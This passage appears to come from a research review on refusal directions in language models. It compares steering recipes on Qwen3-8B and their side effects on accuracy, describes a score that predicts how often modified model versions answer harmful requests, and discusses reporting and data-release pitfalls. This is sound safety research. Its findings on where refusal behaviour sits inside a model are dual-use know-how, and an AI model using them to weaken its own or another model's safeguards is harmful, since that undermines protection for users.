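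For steering, the results for each recipe matter more than the cosines, and they should include side effects. Nguyen and colleagues steered one of their Qwen3-8B models towards refusal at two sets of layers and tested it on harmful prompts with adversarial wording. At the layers where the direction was largest relative to the activations, the share of these prompts that the model answered fell from 32.8 to 5.6 per cent, but accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 59 to 30 per cent. At the layers with the largest causal effect, the share fell only from 31.2 to 20.4 per cent, and accuracy hardly changed. Refusal rates alone would have made the first set of layers look better. The two shares without steering differ by 1.6 points, so differences of that size between recipes may not be meaningful.

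Framings and pipeline details matter most when comparing models, because a choice that favours one model can reverse a ranking. Noël recommends reporting the score for every framing instead of only an average, so that readers can see whether the ranking changes. Cosines between directions from different models are meaningful only if the models use the same coordinates, as versions of one model usually do.

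Huang and colleagues score each modified version of a model by how closely its activations on harmful requests align with the original model's refusal directions. Across 18 versions of three models, the final score had a correlation of 0.934 with how rarely the version answered harmful requests, and the two measures ranked 83 per cent of pairs the same way. The score is therefore useful for deciding which versions to test first. However, all the directions come from one kind of contrast, and directions from refused and answered harmless prompts might produce a different ranking.

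Publishing the vectors lets other researchers test such questions directly. Noël could reanalyse two earlier studies only because both had published their data. But two of the released files stored layers and test items in the opposite order from the rest. The sign of one study's trend with model size depended on which order was correct, and labelled axes would have made that clear.
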